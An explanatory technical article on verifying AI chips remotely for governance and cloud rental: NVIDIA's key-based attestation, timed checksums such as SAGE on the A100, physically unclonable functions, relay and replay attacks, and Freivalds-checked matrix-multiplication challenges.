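# Identifying individual AI chips remotely with timing and computation challenges

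## What it means to identify one chip from a distance

Remote chip identification is the attempt to establish which AI chip is at the other end of a network connection, without physical access to it. AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, and nearly all of those discussed here are NVIDIA graphics processing units (GPUs). One party, the verifier, sends a computation to a machine, the prover, which must return a result, usually by a deadline. The verifier then infers something about the hardware from the result and the time it took.

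Much of the interest in identifying chips remotely comes from people who want to govern AI through the hardware it runs on. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, want to recognise individual chips so that nobody can fool a location check by leaving a substitute chip behind. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, ask whether timed computations can reveal how busy a GPU is when the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer. A customer who rents a GPU by the hour has a simpler version of the problem, which is to check that the GPU is the model on the invoice.

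### The parts of a GPU

A GPU computes with many copies of one processing block, the streaming multiprocessor (SM). HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* lists 144 SMs for the full chip design behind the H100 and 132 for the SXM5 version of the H100. Each SM has 128 ordinary arithmetic cores and four tensor cores, which multiply small matrices. Matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models, according to studies that Monfared and colleagues cite, so the tensor cores do most of the useful work.

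Data reach the SMs through several layers of memory. NVIDIA says the H100 has a 50 MB cache, which holds data that programs use repeatedly. The next layer is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory in the same package as the GPU. NVIDIA lists 141 GB of HBM for the H200, with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. The PCIe link to the host, the ordinary computer that feeds the GPU, carries 128 gigabytes per second, less than 1/37 of the H200's HBM bandwidth.

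A challenge can test any of these parts. Multiplying large matrices loads the tensor cores, and hashing a big block of random data takes measurably longer if the prover has moved the block out of HBM and must fetch it back over PCIe. A virtual machine that holds only a slice of a GPU can reach only some of the parts. But the figures above describe a product model, and every H200 has the same memory capacity and rated bandwidth, so a challenge that measures them accurately still cannot tell two H200s apart.

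### Four claims

A verifier may want to check any of four claims:

- The chip is of a stated model, such as the H100.
- It is the same chip that answered last time.
- It is one particular chip, enrolled earlier. Enrolment means recording a chip's key or fingerprint at a time when the verifier has good reason to think the chip genuine, and a fingerprint is a measurement that serves to recognise it.
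- It is doing the work itself and not relaying the challenge to another machine.

A verifier can recognise a returning chip using only its own notes from the previous session, but those notes may describe an impostor that was there from the start. To recognise an enrolled chip, the verifier needs a record from someone who handled the chip, in most proposals before it was sold. Neither check rules out relaying, in which a genuine, enrolled H100 can sign for a job that a different GPU carried out.

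Whether a test must identify an individual chip or only its model depends on the test's purpose. Monfared and colleagues use small numerical deviations in GPU arithmetic as a signature of the chip model. They say that a prover could hand the work to another GPU of the same model without detection, and they accept this because they want to measure how much computing a certain class of hardware performs. The same gap would make the method unsuitable for tracking a single exported chip.

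### Attestation with the manufacturer's key

The established way to identify a particular chip is by a secret key. Attestation is remotely checkable evidence about what a machine is or what it is running. In vendor-key attestation, this evidence carries a signature that traces back to a key the manufacturer built into the chip. NVIDIA has published only an outline of its system. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the details on an H100, partly by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the GPU.

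At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses on each chip, and nobody can change it afterwards. NVIDIA also signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. When the chip starts up, it derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It then signs the certificate for that pair with the Device Identity Key.

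The verifier's software then collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU (for the attestation key and the device identity) and three from the NVIDIA driver on the host, ending in NVIDIA's root certificate. Since the driver might be compromised, the software replaces the root certificate it received with its own copy. It checks each signature up to the root and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

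The verifier checks the report only after that. Its request for the report includes a nonce, a random number it has just generated; the one in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* is 256 bits long. The GPU returns 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration, and signs the whole report with the attestation key. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then fetches NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware version. It compares these with the records one by one, and the chip fails if any record doesn't match.

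NVIDIA describes the outcome as cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware. The results listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* also include the hardware model and an identifier for the device. Vendor-key attestation can therefore identify the model, a returning chip and an enrolled chip, with more certainty than any physical measurement of a GPU is likely to provide. It doesn't rule out relaying, because nothing on NVIDIA's list concerns response time, location or the path the request took. A host could forward the nonce to a genuine H100 in another country and return a valid report. Confidential computing, a mode in which the GPU and a protected virtual machine shield their data from the host's owner, partly addresses this. The driver and the GPU agree on session keys and encrypt what passes between them, so a different device cannot take over the job unnoticed,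 but the chip's location remains unknown.

### Why anyone wants an alternative

Many GPUs do not support attestation. In 2024, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum asked which chips did and was told "effectively just Hopper", the generation of the H100 (*About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*). NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now includes the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 BSE, its release notes add the H20 and H800, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists confidential computing support for the newer Rubin generation. Older data-centre chips such as the A100 and T4 are on none of these lists. Attestation also requires a host with a recent Intel or AMD processor that has matching security features, and an operator willing to switch on confidential computing mode.

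The method also requires trust in the manufacturer. NVIDIA issues the certificates, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values, and most of the relevant firmware is closed to outsiders. Intel offers a third-party verification service, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service and returns no result if NVIDIA's is unavailable. Relying on NVIDIA is probably fine for a bank renting cloud capacity, but two governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty may not both want an American company as the root of trust.

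Tee and Happel give the most weight to the objection about physical attacks. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists basic physical attacks, such as devices that listen in on the PCIe bus, among the threats that confidential computing addresses, but it puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Someone who extracted a chip's key could sign reports on any other machine without the verifier noticing. Gu and colleagues stress that opening a modern GPU package is difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. This offers some protection against a thief with one chip, but less against a state that has thousands and can accept losing a few.

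Recognising a chip by its physical peculiarities is therefore appealing, because there is no stored key to steal. A physically unclonable function (PUF) takes a challenge and returns a response that depends on uncontrolled manufacturing differences, so two chips of the same design respond differently. Tee and Happel set out what a PUF must achieve on a GPU. Its responses must be consistent for each chip and differ between chips. It should run as ordinary software, with no change to the manufacturing process and no extra measuring equipment. An adversary without live access to the chip must be unable to produce the right response in time, even with the code and other chips' responses to the same challenge. Tee and Happel call this last condition difficult, and it is, because a signature scheme rests on mathematical problems that cryptographers have studied for decades, whereas the claim that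 nobody can simulate a given GPU well enough rests on nobody having done it so far.

### Deadlines, replay and relay

What the verifier observes is a sum:

observed time = network time + computing time

It sets a deadline *D* and rejects any answer that arrives later. For the deadline to mean something, two inequalities have to hold:

slowest honest response ≤ *D* < fastest dishonest response

The left-hand side is a matter of measurement. The right-hand side is much harder to establish, because the minimum runs over every dishonest route that anyone might devise: a cleverer program, a faster chip, an overclocked chip, a cluster that splits the task. If even one of them beats *D*, a punctual answer proves little. (Timed checksums, for instance, depend on the claim that no tampered version of the program can keep pace with the original.)

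Relaying a challenge takes time because signals travel at a finite speed. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so passing a challenge to a machine 100 km away and back adds at least one millisecond. Proposals for location checks rely on the same physics. If the computation takes one second on an honest chip and varies by 1% from run to run, that 10-millisecond variation is enough to hide a detour to a machine 1,000 km away. Tee and Happel make the same point in general terms, and add that a steady running time isn't enough to rule out a relay, because an adversary who speeds up the computation can use the time saved to reach a more distant machine. Short computations are therefore better for detecting relays, though long ones give a clearer measurement of the hardware. A relay to the next rack adds only microseconds, which is too little for any deadline set across the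 internet to detect.

Monfared and colleagues describe a concrete version of the timing test. In each round, the verifier generates challenges with fresh random salts, starts a timer, and sends them in one batch. The GPU solves them all and returns a single hash of the combined answers. The verifier checks the hash and stops the timer, subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay, and records the remainder. After many rounds, it averages these times and accepts if the average is no more than 1/λ, where λ is the minimum expected number of rounds per second. If λ is 0.5, the average must not exceed two seconds.

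This test measures the rate of work, and it has weaknesses as a test of identity. A prover whose connection is faster than the fixed allowance gets the difference as extra computing time. The average can also hide a few slow rounds among many fast ones. As written, the algorithm leaves rounds with wrong answers out of the average, so a real deployment would also need a rule for how many failures to tolerate.

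The fresh salts prevent replay, in which the prover stores an old answer and sends it again. Replay is an especially serious problem for PUFs. If each chip had only one fingerprint on record, an adversary could answer honestly once, save the result, ship the chip abroad and keep sending the saved copy. Tee and Happel therefore make the fingerprint depend on a seed that the verifier chooses. Each seed should be used only once, and there must be too many possible seeds for the adversary to work through them all in advance.

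Nobody can calculate what a PUF will answer, so the verifier has to record an answer at enrolment for each seed it will ever use. A daily check for five years requires 1,825 recorded answers per chip. A checksum or a matrix product doesn't require stored answers, because the verifier can work out or check the correct result for any new challenge. But every chip that computes properly gets the same result, and other machines can get it too. The result therefore can't identify an individual chip, however hard the computation is, and identification has to depend entirely on how long the response takes.

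### Errors, and the cost of searching

A verifier can pass the wrong chip, a false accept, or fail the right one, a false reject. Loosening the deadline or tolerating a larger mismatch between fingerprints reduces false rejects but increases false accepts. Even a low error rate affects many chips in a large fleet. If a million genuine chips are each checked once a day and the false-reject rate is 0.1%, about a thousand fail every day. Rechecking the failures would reduce that to about one a day if the two errors are independent, as they might be when network congestion is the cause.

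Errors in repeated checks are not independent when the chip itself has changed. This has happened even with vendor-key attestation. NVIDIA warns that a repair procedure on certain Hopper GPUs permanently disables faulty memory channels by programming fuses, which alters the measurements that attestation verifies. With some driver versions, a genuine, working GPU can then fail attestation and will keep failing when the check is repeated. Fingerprints based on physical behaviour are presumably more susceptible, since temperature and age may also change them.

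Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on whether the verifier is checking a claimed identity or searching a population. Checking a claim takes one comparison. If the prover says it is chip 4,217, the verifier compares its answer with that chip's record. Searching a population means comparing the answer with every record. If a random wrong chip matches a fingerprint one time in a thousand, that may be good enough for checking a claim, but a search through a million records would return about a thousand wrong matches along with the right one. An adversary can also search his own chips for a match. If he owns a thousand spare chips, the chance that at least one of them passes for the chip he wants to hide is about 63%.

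The accuracy that Tee and Happel report is for a small search, in which they matched each new fingerprint to the closest one on record among 24 chips. This procedure always picks one of the 24, even when the fingerprint comes from a chip that was never enrolled, so the result is little evidence of how often the method would falsely accept an outside chip.

How much information does a search need? A fingerprint of *b* bits can take 2^*b* different values, and to give each of *N* chips a value of its own, 2^*b* must be at least *N*. Hence

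*b* ≥ log₂ *N*

Telling a million chips apart requires a fingerprint with at least 20 bits of information, since log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.93, while telling 24 chips apart takes fewer than five.

Twenty bits is the minimum for a million chips, and it is enough only if someone assigns the values so that no two chips share one, as a manufacturer does with serial numbers. Manufacturing variation produces values at random. With a million chips and about a million possible values, the expected number of pairs with identical fingerprints is nearly half a million. The fingerprint needs about 40 bits for a better-than-even chance that no two chips match. Only stable differences count towards the total. A quantity that varies as much between two runs on one chip as it does between two chips adds almost nothing, however many decimal places the measurement has, and two quantities that rise and fall together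 add little more than one would alone.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

How much any of this can establish depends on which parts of the remote system are honest. Monfared and colleagues distinguish four settings.

| Setting | Host computer | GPU | What the verifier has to work with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1 | Untrusted | Untrusted | Answers and their timing |
| Case 2 | Protected environment on the processor | Untrusted | Honest issuing and logging of challenges |
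| Case 3 | Confidential computing | Confidential computing | A secure channel to the GPU, but no guaranteed account of how its resources are used |
| Case 4 | Trusted | Untrusted | A trusted machine directly attached to the GPU |

In practice, the cases differ largely in where the timing can be done. In Case 4, the host can time the GPU over a PCIe cable, with no internet in between, so even a modest detour is hard to hide. Case 2 allows something similar as long as the protected environment stays secure, but Monfared and colleagues doubt that it will, given the record of successful attacks on such environments. In Case 3, vendor-key attestation applies, and they see timing as a supplement that could show how hard the GPU is working.

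They concentrate on Case 1, in which the operator of the host may have altered the GPU's firmware, may present one GPU under the name of another, and may forward challenges anywhere. They describe their own measurements in this setting as heuristic indicators and do not claim that they are proof. A regulator asking about exported chips in a data centre abroad is ordinarily in this situation too, unless the operator agrees to turn on confidential computing.

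## A timed checksum on the A100

NVIDIA does not list the A100 among the chips that support attestation, so assurance about what an A100 is running has to come from another source. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) presents a software-based attestation method that needs no key inside the GPU. A program on the GPU computes a checksum over its own instructions while a trusted party times it. A correct answer within the deadline is supposed to mean that the GPU is running that exact program and nothing else. Versions of software-based attestation for ordinary processors date back to the early 2000s.

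The timekeeper is a program that runs on the same machine as the GPU, inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that the host's operating system cannot read. A remote party first attests the enclave and then relies on its reports about the GPU. This is close to Case 2 of Monfared and colleagues, except that Ivanov and colleagues also trust the GPU's hardware and firmware. Their adversary controls all the other software on the host and can insert messages on the bus between the processor and the GPU.

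### Computing the checksum

The enclave copies the checksum program into a buffer in the GPU's memory and pads the buffer with pseudo-random data. It then starts its clock and sends the challenge, which contains a separate random value for each of the A100's 108 SMs. Each SM runs parallel copies of the program, called threads, and uses its random value to set their starting state.

Every thread keeps a running checksum *C* and repeats a loop. In each pass it reads a four-byte word *D* from the buffer and adds it to the checksum:

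address of *D* = start of buffer + (4*C* mod buffer size)

*C* ← *C* + *D*

The next address depends on *C*, which depends on the challenge and on every word read so far. An adversary who has changed one instruction and kept the original word elsewhere must redirect any read of the changed word to the clean copy. He cannot predict when such a read will happen, so his program has to check the address of every read. He could instead skip these checks and hope that no read lands on the changed word, but Ivanov and colleagues put the chance of this at 0.85% after 2.5 million reads in a region of 524,288 words.

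In a subtler attack, the adversary runs a tampered copy of the program but points its reads at an untouched original. Adding the program's current position in memory to the checksum doesn't prevent this, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) explain in a preprint of the same work, because the adversary can replace the instruction that looks up the position with one that supplies the expected number, without taking any longer. They use self-modifying code instead. The loop contains the instruction *C* ← *C* + (*C* >> *N*), which shifts the checksum right by *N* bits and adds the result. In every pass the program overwrites *N* inside that instruction with a value taken from the current checksum, so an adversary with two copies would have to keep changing both.

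Reading from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 clock cycles. Idle threads would leave room for someone else's instructions, so the loop fills the wait with shifts and additions that alternate between two arithmetic pipelines. At the end, the GPU adds up the threads' checksums in groups of 32, called warps, then across each block of 1,024 threads, and finally across the whole chip. The enclave receives one number and compares it with its own result.

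### Setting up a key

A correct checksum would be of little use if the adversary could take over the GPU a moment later, so SAGE uses the checksum to establish a secret key between the enclave and the program that has just responded.

The enclave picks a secret number *a*, computes *v*₀ = *g*^*a* mod *p*, and hashes the result twice to get *v*₁ and *v*₂. It sends *v*₂ to the GPU as the challenge. The GPU computes the checksum *c*, draws a random number *r*, and hashes the two together to get *w*₀, then hashes twice more to get *w*₁ and *w*₂. The GPU then returns *w*₂ with an authentication code keyed by *c*, and the enclave stops the timer.

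Only a GPU running the genuine program should have *c* so early, so the code ties *w*₂ to that GPU. An adversary who works out *c* afterwards is too late, because the enclave already holds *w*₂. The two sides then reveal the earlier links of their chains step by step, and the GPU sends *g*^*b* mod *p* for a secret *b*. Both can now compute the shared key, *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*. Ivanov and colleagues checked this exchange with a formal verification tool, assuming that the checksum works as a short-lived secret. The tool cannot check that assumption, because it depends on timing.

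The GPU gets *r* from race conditions, in which threads access the same memory at once and the outcome is unpredictable. (A fingerprint built on races would need the opposite, outcomes that recur on the same chip.)

### Why tampering should cost time

Registers are the fastest storage in an SM. The checksum program runs 2,048 threads on each SM and assigns 32 registers to each thread, which uses all 65,536 of the SM's registers. If the adversary's extra code needs another register, some value has to move to shared memory, which is slightly farther away within the SM. Ivanov and colleagues give a latency of 4 cycles for registers and 30 for shared memory, so each use of the displaced value takes 26 cycles longer.

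A GPU is good at hiding delays, however, because it switches to other threads while one waits. An A100's SM can hold 64 warps and choose up to four of them to run in each cycle. If one pass of the loop contains *X* cycles of useful work and *Y* cycles of waiting, the SM can hide all the waiting as long as

*Y* ≤ *X*(64/4 − 1) = 15*X*

A loop of about 428 useful cycles leaves room for some 6,400 cycles of waiting, far more than one memory read needs. By the same rule, the 26 extra cycles could also be hidden. But the GPU cannot hide the work of moving the value out and back, because those instructions take up slots in the pipelines, and a program that already fills every slot must run longer to fit them in.

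All of this depends on the original program being as fast as possible. If there is a faster way to compute the same checksum, the adversary can use it and tamper in the time saved. NVIDIA publishes little about the A100's native instructions, so Ivanov and colleagues decoded the format and generated the code directly. Their code ran about 230% faster than the version NVIDIA's tools produced, which gives an idea of how much an adversary could have sped up an ordinary program. In the preprint, they argued that no further optimisation was possible because the code reached the GPU's peak performance. But a program can keep every pipeline busy and still take more steps than necessary. In the 2023 version, they drop that argument and cite an existing mathematical method that might supply a proof.

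### Half a second, give or take a millisecond

Ivanov and colleagues tested four versions on A100s, with these results:

| Version | Instructions in the main loop | Passes | Average time on the GPU | Share of peak speed | Time to compute the expected answer on a processor (AMD / Intel) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic checksum | 428 | 100,000 | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| Basic checksum with one added instruction | 429 | 100,000 | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
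| Self-modifying checksum | 8,342 | 1,000 | 0.1309 s | 75% | 9.99 s / 47.0 s |
| Self-modifying checksum with an inner loop | 8,342 | 1,000 | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s / 2,337 s |

Over 100 runs, the basic version's time had a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. They set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and estimated that an honest GPU would miss it about 0.5% of the time and have to try again. To simulate an attack, they added a single instruction that does nothing, which raised the average by 3.6 milliseconds, or 0.7%. The minimum time they report for this version was 0.4966 seconds, just 0.2 milliseconds past the deadline. They conclude that it is "impossible" to insert even one instruction undetected. This is impressive control over a GPU, but a gap of 0.2 milliseconds in a laboratory is weak evidence for that claim.

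The bigger problem is that the attack test used the version without self-modifying code, which is the defence against running a tampered copy. Adding that defence spoils the timing, because the A100 caches recently used instructions and keeps running the old version of a changed instruction until the program pushes it out of the cache. The only way to push it out is to make the loop larger than the 128-kilobyte cache, which is why the loop has 8,342 instructions. The GPU then spends much of its time waiting for instructions, and a quarter of its peak capacity goes unused. One extra instruction in a loop of that length adds about 0.012% to the work, whereas the basic version's running time already varied by 0.18% from run to run. The researchers report no variance and no attack test for the self-modifying version.

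An inner loop restores the GPU to full speed, but the Intel processor then needs 39 minutes to compute the expected answer, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. They suggest that NVIDIA could solve the problem with an instruction that clears the cache. No version of the prototype combines both protections at a practical speed.

### Any A100 will do

SAGE would not detect the replacement of one A100 with another. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifier already knows the GPU's model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed, because the machine's owner or a trusted cloud provider has taken care of the hardware. They designed SAGE to defend against remote attackers who alter software. In the preprint, if a server has several identical GPUs, the verifier can select any of them.

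Like any checksum, this one has the same correct answer on every machine. The AMD processor computes it in 21.6 seconds without a GPU, so the only evidence about the hardware is the half-second response time. That rules out much slower devices, but a faster GPU with a suitable program could finish early and delay its answer. An A100 running above its usual clock speed could also execute extra instructions and still answer on time.

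During a session, the shared key lets the enclave recognise the GPU that answered, as long as nobody extracts the key. A new session can be with any A100 that can meet the deadline.

### Why the verifier sits next to the GPU

Ivanov and colleagues put the latency of the PCIe connection at about 500 nanoseconds, which is small enough to treat as a constant because it is roughly 1/1,800 of the standard deviation in the checksum's running time. A verifier across the internet can't treat its latency as constant. Suppose the delay varies by 20 milliseconds and the verifier extends the deadline by that much to avoid failing honest GPUs. If each added instruction lengthens the running time by 3.6 milliseconds, an adversary can add five and still meet the deadline. The adversary could also leave the program unchanged and relay the challenge to an A100 some 2,000 km away.

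Running the checksum a hundred times longer would make tampering detectable again, since one extra instruction would add 360 milliseconds. But an attacker who relayed the challenge to a GPU only 1% faster would then gain about half a second, enough to send the challenge anywhere on Earth and get the answer back.

Ivanov and colleagues instead recommend a short checksum to counter relays, and the preprint also recommends repeating it frequently. They report no experiment with a relay. In a server with several GPUs, they propose to establish trust in the most powerful one first and work down, so that a faster, unchecked GPU can't compute the checksum for the one under test. This doesn't reveal which of several identical GPUs did the work.

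### The genuinity dispute

Twenty years earlier, *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems* (Kennell and Jamieson, 2003) had proposed a timed checksum that would work over a network. In its example, an administrator is deciding whether to let remote computers use a file server. One of them might be a simulator, a program that imitates a computer and lets its owner watch and alter everything in the simulated machine.

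They solved this by mixing side effects of the processor's operation into the checksum. A processor keeps recent translations of memory addresses in a small table, the TLB, and a miss occurs when it needs a translation that isn't there. In the simplest version of the test, the program adds a word from a pseudo-random address to the checksum, then combines the result with the number of misses so far. A real processor updates the TLB automatically, while a simulator has to track it in software. Kennell and Jamieson cite work in which simulating memory in full detail made a simulator at least ten times slower.

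A tenfold time difference can remain detectable despite long network delays that would hide a 0.7% difference. Kennell and Jamieson recommended long tests because the gap between the real processor and the best simulator grows with the length of the test. They acknowledged that faster computers would eventually simulate older processors in time, so the test would have to stop accepting the oldest models. Their test checked the processor model and its software. The expected answer could come from a reference machine or a slow simulation, and any properly configured machine of the same type should produce it.

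A year later, in *Side Effects Are Not Sufficient to Authenticate Software*, Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004) reported a working "substitution attack" on the system. They also argued that such schemes were impractical and unlikely to succeed without trusted hardware.

In *Pioneer*, Seshadri, Luk and colleagues (2005) tried again without trusted hardware, on an Intel Pentium IV Xeon, and used the result to build a detector for rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside an operating system. Pioneer's checksum program was meant to be as fast as possible. It alternated arithmetic and logical instructions so that nobody could reorder them, a technique SAGE takes from it. Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi note in *Conqueror* that researchers found ways around Pioneer, for example by making the processor's TLBs inconsistent with each other, and that it did not cover attackers who control a hypervisor,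 the layer beneath the operating system that runs virtual machines.

SAGE partly supports the sceptics. The GPU needs no built-in key, but the scheme relies on Intel's trusted hardware, SGX, to measure time, so any weakness in SGX also weakens the scheme. Ivanov and colleagues mention the deprecation of SGX as an example of how quickly hardware security schemes come and go.

### Binding the checksum to one device

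For its answer to depend on a particular chip, the checksum needs a value that only that chip can produce. *PUFatt* (Kong, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2014) gets this value from a physical unclonable function (PUF), which feeds the same numbers into two identically designed adders in a processor. Tiny manufacturing differences determine which adder finishes each bit first, and the results for all the bits form the PUF's response.

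In every round, the processor queries the PUF with a challenge *x* and gets a response *z*. It feeds *z*, the previous checksum and a word of memory into the next step, which produces a new checksum and the next *x*. The verifier accepts if the final checksum is right and arrives on time. It can calculate the PUF's responses from a table of the chip's internal delays, so it doesn't need stored answers. The manufacturer reads out the delays once and then disables access to them. The table needs the same protection as a secret key, because anyone who obtained it could imitate the chip.

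An adversary without the table might use the genuine chip only for its PUF responses and compute the checksum on a faster machine. Kong and colleagues assume that the chip's external connections are far too slow to carry the responses out in time, but they had small devices such as sensor nodes in mind, and a data-centre GPU has much faster connections. The protocol would still slow this attack, because each challenge depends on the round before. With 100,000 rounds and 10 microseconds for each exchange between the machines, the exchanges would add one second. Sending the entire task to the genuine chip would take only one round trip. The right chip would then do the computation, but it might not be where the verifier expects it to be.

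PUFatt also defends against overclocking. The PUF runs on the processor's clock, and if the clock is too fast, the processor records the outputs before the adders have finished and gets wrong responses. This works only if the normal clock speed is already close to the fastest the adders can handle.

Most of the evidence comes from simulation. With a million challenges, the 32-bit responses of different simulated chips differed by 11.48 bits on average, while repeated responses from the same chip differed by only 3.62 bits. Scrambling the responses raised the difference between chips to 14.28 bits. The hardware test used two boards with reprogrammable chips and a 16-bit version of the PUF. Before scrambling, responses from the two boards differed by 3.0 bits on average, while repeated responses from one board differed by 2.9 bits.

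Kong and colleagues consider the hardware results consistent with the simulation. It is hard to agree, because the difference between the boards before scrambling (3.0 bits) was almost the same as the noise (2.9 bits). The scheme has to correct a chip's errors before it scrambles the response, and error correction strong enough to remove the noise would tend to remove the difference as well. After scrambling, the boards differed by 6.6 bits, but scrambling also magnifies any uncorrected errors. In any case, two boards are too few to estimate how often one chip passes for another.

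The A100 cannot run PUFatt, which requires additional circuitry and two new processor instructions. Ivanov and colleagues considered existing GPU-based PUFs as a source of random numbers for SAGE, but rejected them because the PUFs required resetting the GPU or relied on settings the adversary could control, such as voltage.

### GPU attestation since SAGE

Researchers still study timing as a basis for trust, for instance in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), but recent work on GPU attestation has concentrated on other questions. SAGE checks a program before it starts, but Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) point out in *WarpGuard* that malicious input can still divert a genuine program while it runs, by overflowing a buffer and overwriting the program's return address. Their system checks the path each warp takes through the code against the permitted paths. It also records which part of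 the host's program launched each GPU program, so that an attacker can't substitute another genuine one.

WarpGuard was tested on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. It trusts the operating system and the GPU driver, which SAGE's adversary controls, and it isn't designed to identify which chip is running the code.

*EnclaveX* (2026) combines a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor with an H200 in confidential computing mode. Its attestation of the application adds about 1% to the time needed to attest the virtual machine and the GPU. The evidence about the H200 comes from the GPU's built-in attestation, not from a timed computation.

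## Matrix-multiplication challenges in the laboratory and in a compute marketplace

The verifier has to compute the whole checksum itself to check a SAGE response, which takes much longer on an ordinary processor than on the GPU. A matrix product takes far less computation to check than to produce. Matrix multiplication also occupies the tensor cores, which SAGE's additions and shifts leave idle.

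In a matrix-multiplication challenge, or GEMM challenge (for "general matrix multiplication"), the verifier sends a fresh random seed and starts a clock. The prover uses an agreed pseudo-random generator to expand the seed into two large matrices, *A* and *B*, multiplies them, and returns the product *C* or a hash of it. The verifier then stops the clock and checks the product. Sending a seed instead of the matrices saves a lot of time, because each matrix has more than a billion entries at the size Monfared and colleagues chose.

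The matrices have to be random as well as new, because some matrices are easy to multiply. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) addresses this problem for a cryptocurrency whose miners would earn rewards by multiplying matrices of their choice. A miner who chose matrices full of zeros would have nothing to compute. The simplest remedy is to add noise matrices *E* and *F*, which depend on a seed, to the miner's matrices *A* and *B*, and require the product (*A* + *E*)(*B* + *F*). If every entry of *E* and *F* is random, a shortcut to this product would also be a faster way to multiply random matrices in general, which would be a breakthrough in algorithms.

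The shortcut exists if *E* and *F* have low rank, meaning each is the product of an *n* × *r* matrix and an *r* × *n* matrix, with *r* much smaller than *n*. A miner whose matrices are all zeros then needs only about *n*²*r* steps instead of *n*³. A verifier who picks the matrices can prevent this by making every entry random.

Algorithms that need fewer than *n*³ steps have existed since Strassen's in 1969. Komargodski and colleagues consider them impractical on any imaginable hardware, because they are faster only for enormous matrices or need a lot of memory. Strassen's method replaces eight half-size products with seven, so one round of it saves at most an eighth of the multiplications. A verifier who wants to detect a 10% difference in speed can't entirely ignore even that small saving.

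### Checking a product without repeating it

Rūsiņš Freivalds published the usual check in 1977. The verifier picks a random vector *x* with *N* entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It computes *Bx*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*.

If *C* really is *AB*, the two vectors agree. If it isn't, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has at least one non-zero entry, say *d* in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of the vector *Dx* is then

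(*Dx*)ᵢ = *d* · *x*ⱼ + *s*

where *s* is the contribution of all the other entries in the row. Whatever *s* is, the two possible values of *x*ⱼ give two different results, *s* and *s* + *d*, and at most one of them is zero. So a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. If the verifier repeats the check with *k* independent vectors, a wrong product passes all of them with probability at most 2^−*k*.

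Monfared and colleagues use five vectors, for which the bound is 1/32, or about 3%. This bound applies to a product with errors in a single column, which saves the prover almost no work. If the matrices are random and he leaves *m* columns of *C* blank, he passes one check practically only if all *m* corresponding entries of *x* are zero. This has probability 2^−*m*, so he passes all five checks with probability 2^−5*m*. Leaving out ten columns in a matrix with 32,768 columns would save him 0.03% of the work, and he would succeed about once in 10^15 attempts.

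The matrices of Monfared and colleagues have *N* = 32,768 rows and columns. Each of the *N*² entries of the product takes *N* multiplications and about as many additions, while each check takes three products of a matrix and a vector:

full multiplication: 2*N*³ ≈ 7.0 × 10^13 operations

five checks: 5 × 3 × 2*N*² ≈ 3.2 × 10^10 operations

Multiplying therefore takes about 2,200 times as much computation as checking, and a verifier can check without a GPU. Even using 20 vectors, which reduces the bound to about one in a million, would take less than 1/500 of the computation needed for the multiplication.

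The size of the answer is a bigger problem. In 32-bit numbers, *C* takes up 4.3 GB, which takes 3.4 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit connection. The multiplication takes only 70 milliseconds at 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers, so the measured time would mainly be the time spent sending the result.

The prover can instead commit to *C* by sending a hash of it before the deadline, then upload the matrix later. He can avoid the upload by multiplying *C* by the test vectors himself, but the verifier then has to reveal them to him, and it must wait until it has the hash. A prover who knows a test vector *x* in advance can compute *A*(*Bx*) with as few operations as the verifier and make up a matrix that gives the same result when multiplied by *x*.

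Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, carried out this attack on a system for publishing hardware benchmarks that readers can check for themselves. When the test vectors came from a seed fixed in advance, they could hide an error half as large as the product. A coordinated version of the attack passed verification on four machines at once. Their remedy is to derive the test vectors from a hash of the claimed product, so nobody can know the vectors until the product is final. A verifier that is online during the test can instead wait for the hash before choosing the vectors, which also prevents the prover from trying one altered product after another until one passes.

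Even after committing, a prover without the product could answer with *A*(*Bx*) and claim that it is *Cx*. The verifier should therefore also request randomly chosen rows of *C*, check that they belong to the committed matrix, and multiply them by *x*. The commitment has to be a tree of hashes so that the prover can reveal one row at a time. Each row is 131 kilobytes. If a prover had computed only 90% of the rows, requesting 50 random rows would expose the prover more than 99% of the time and require less than 7 megabytes of data.

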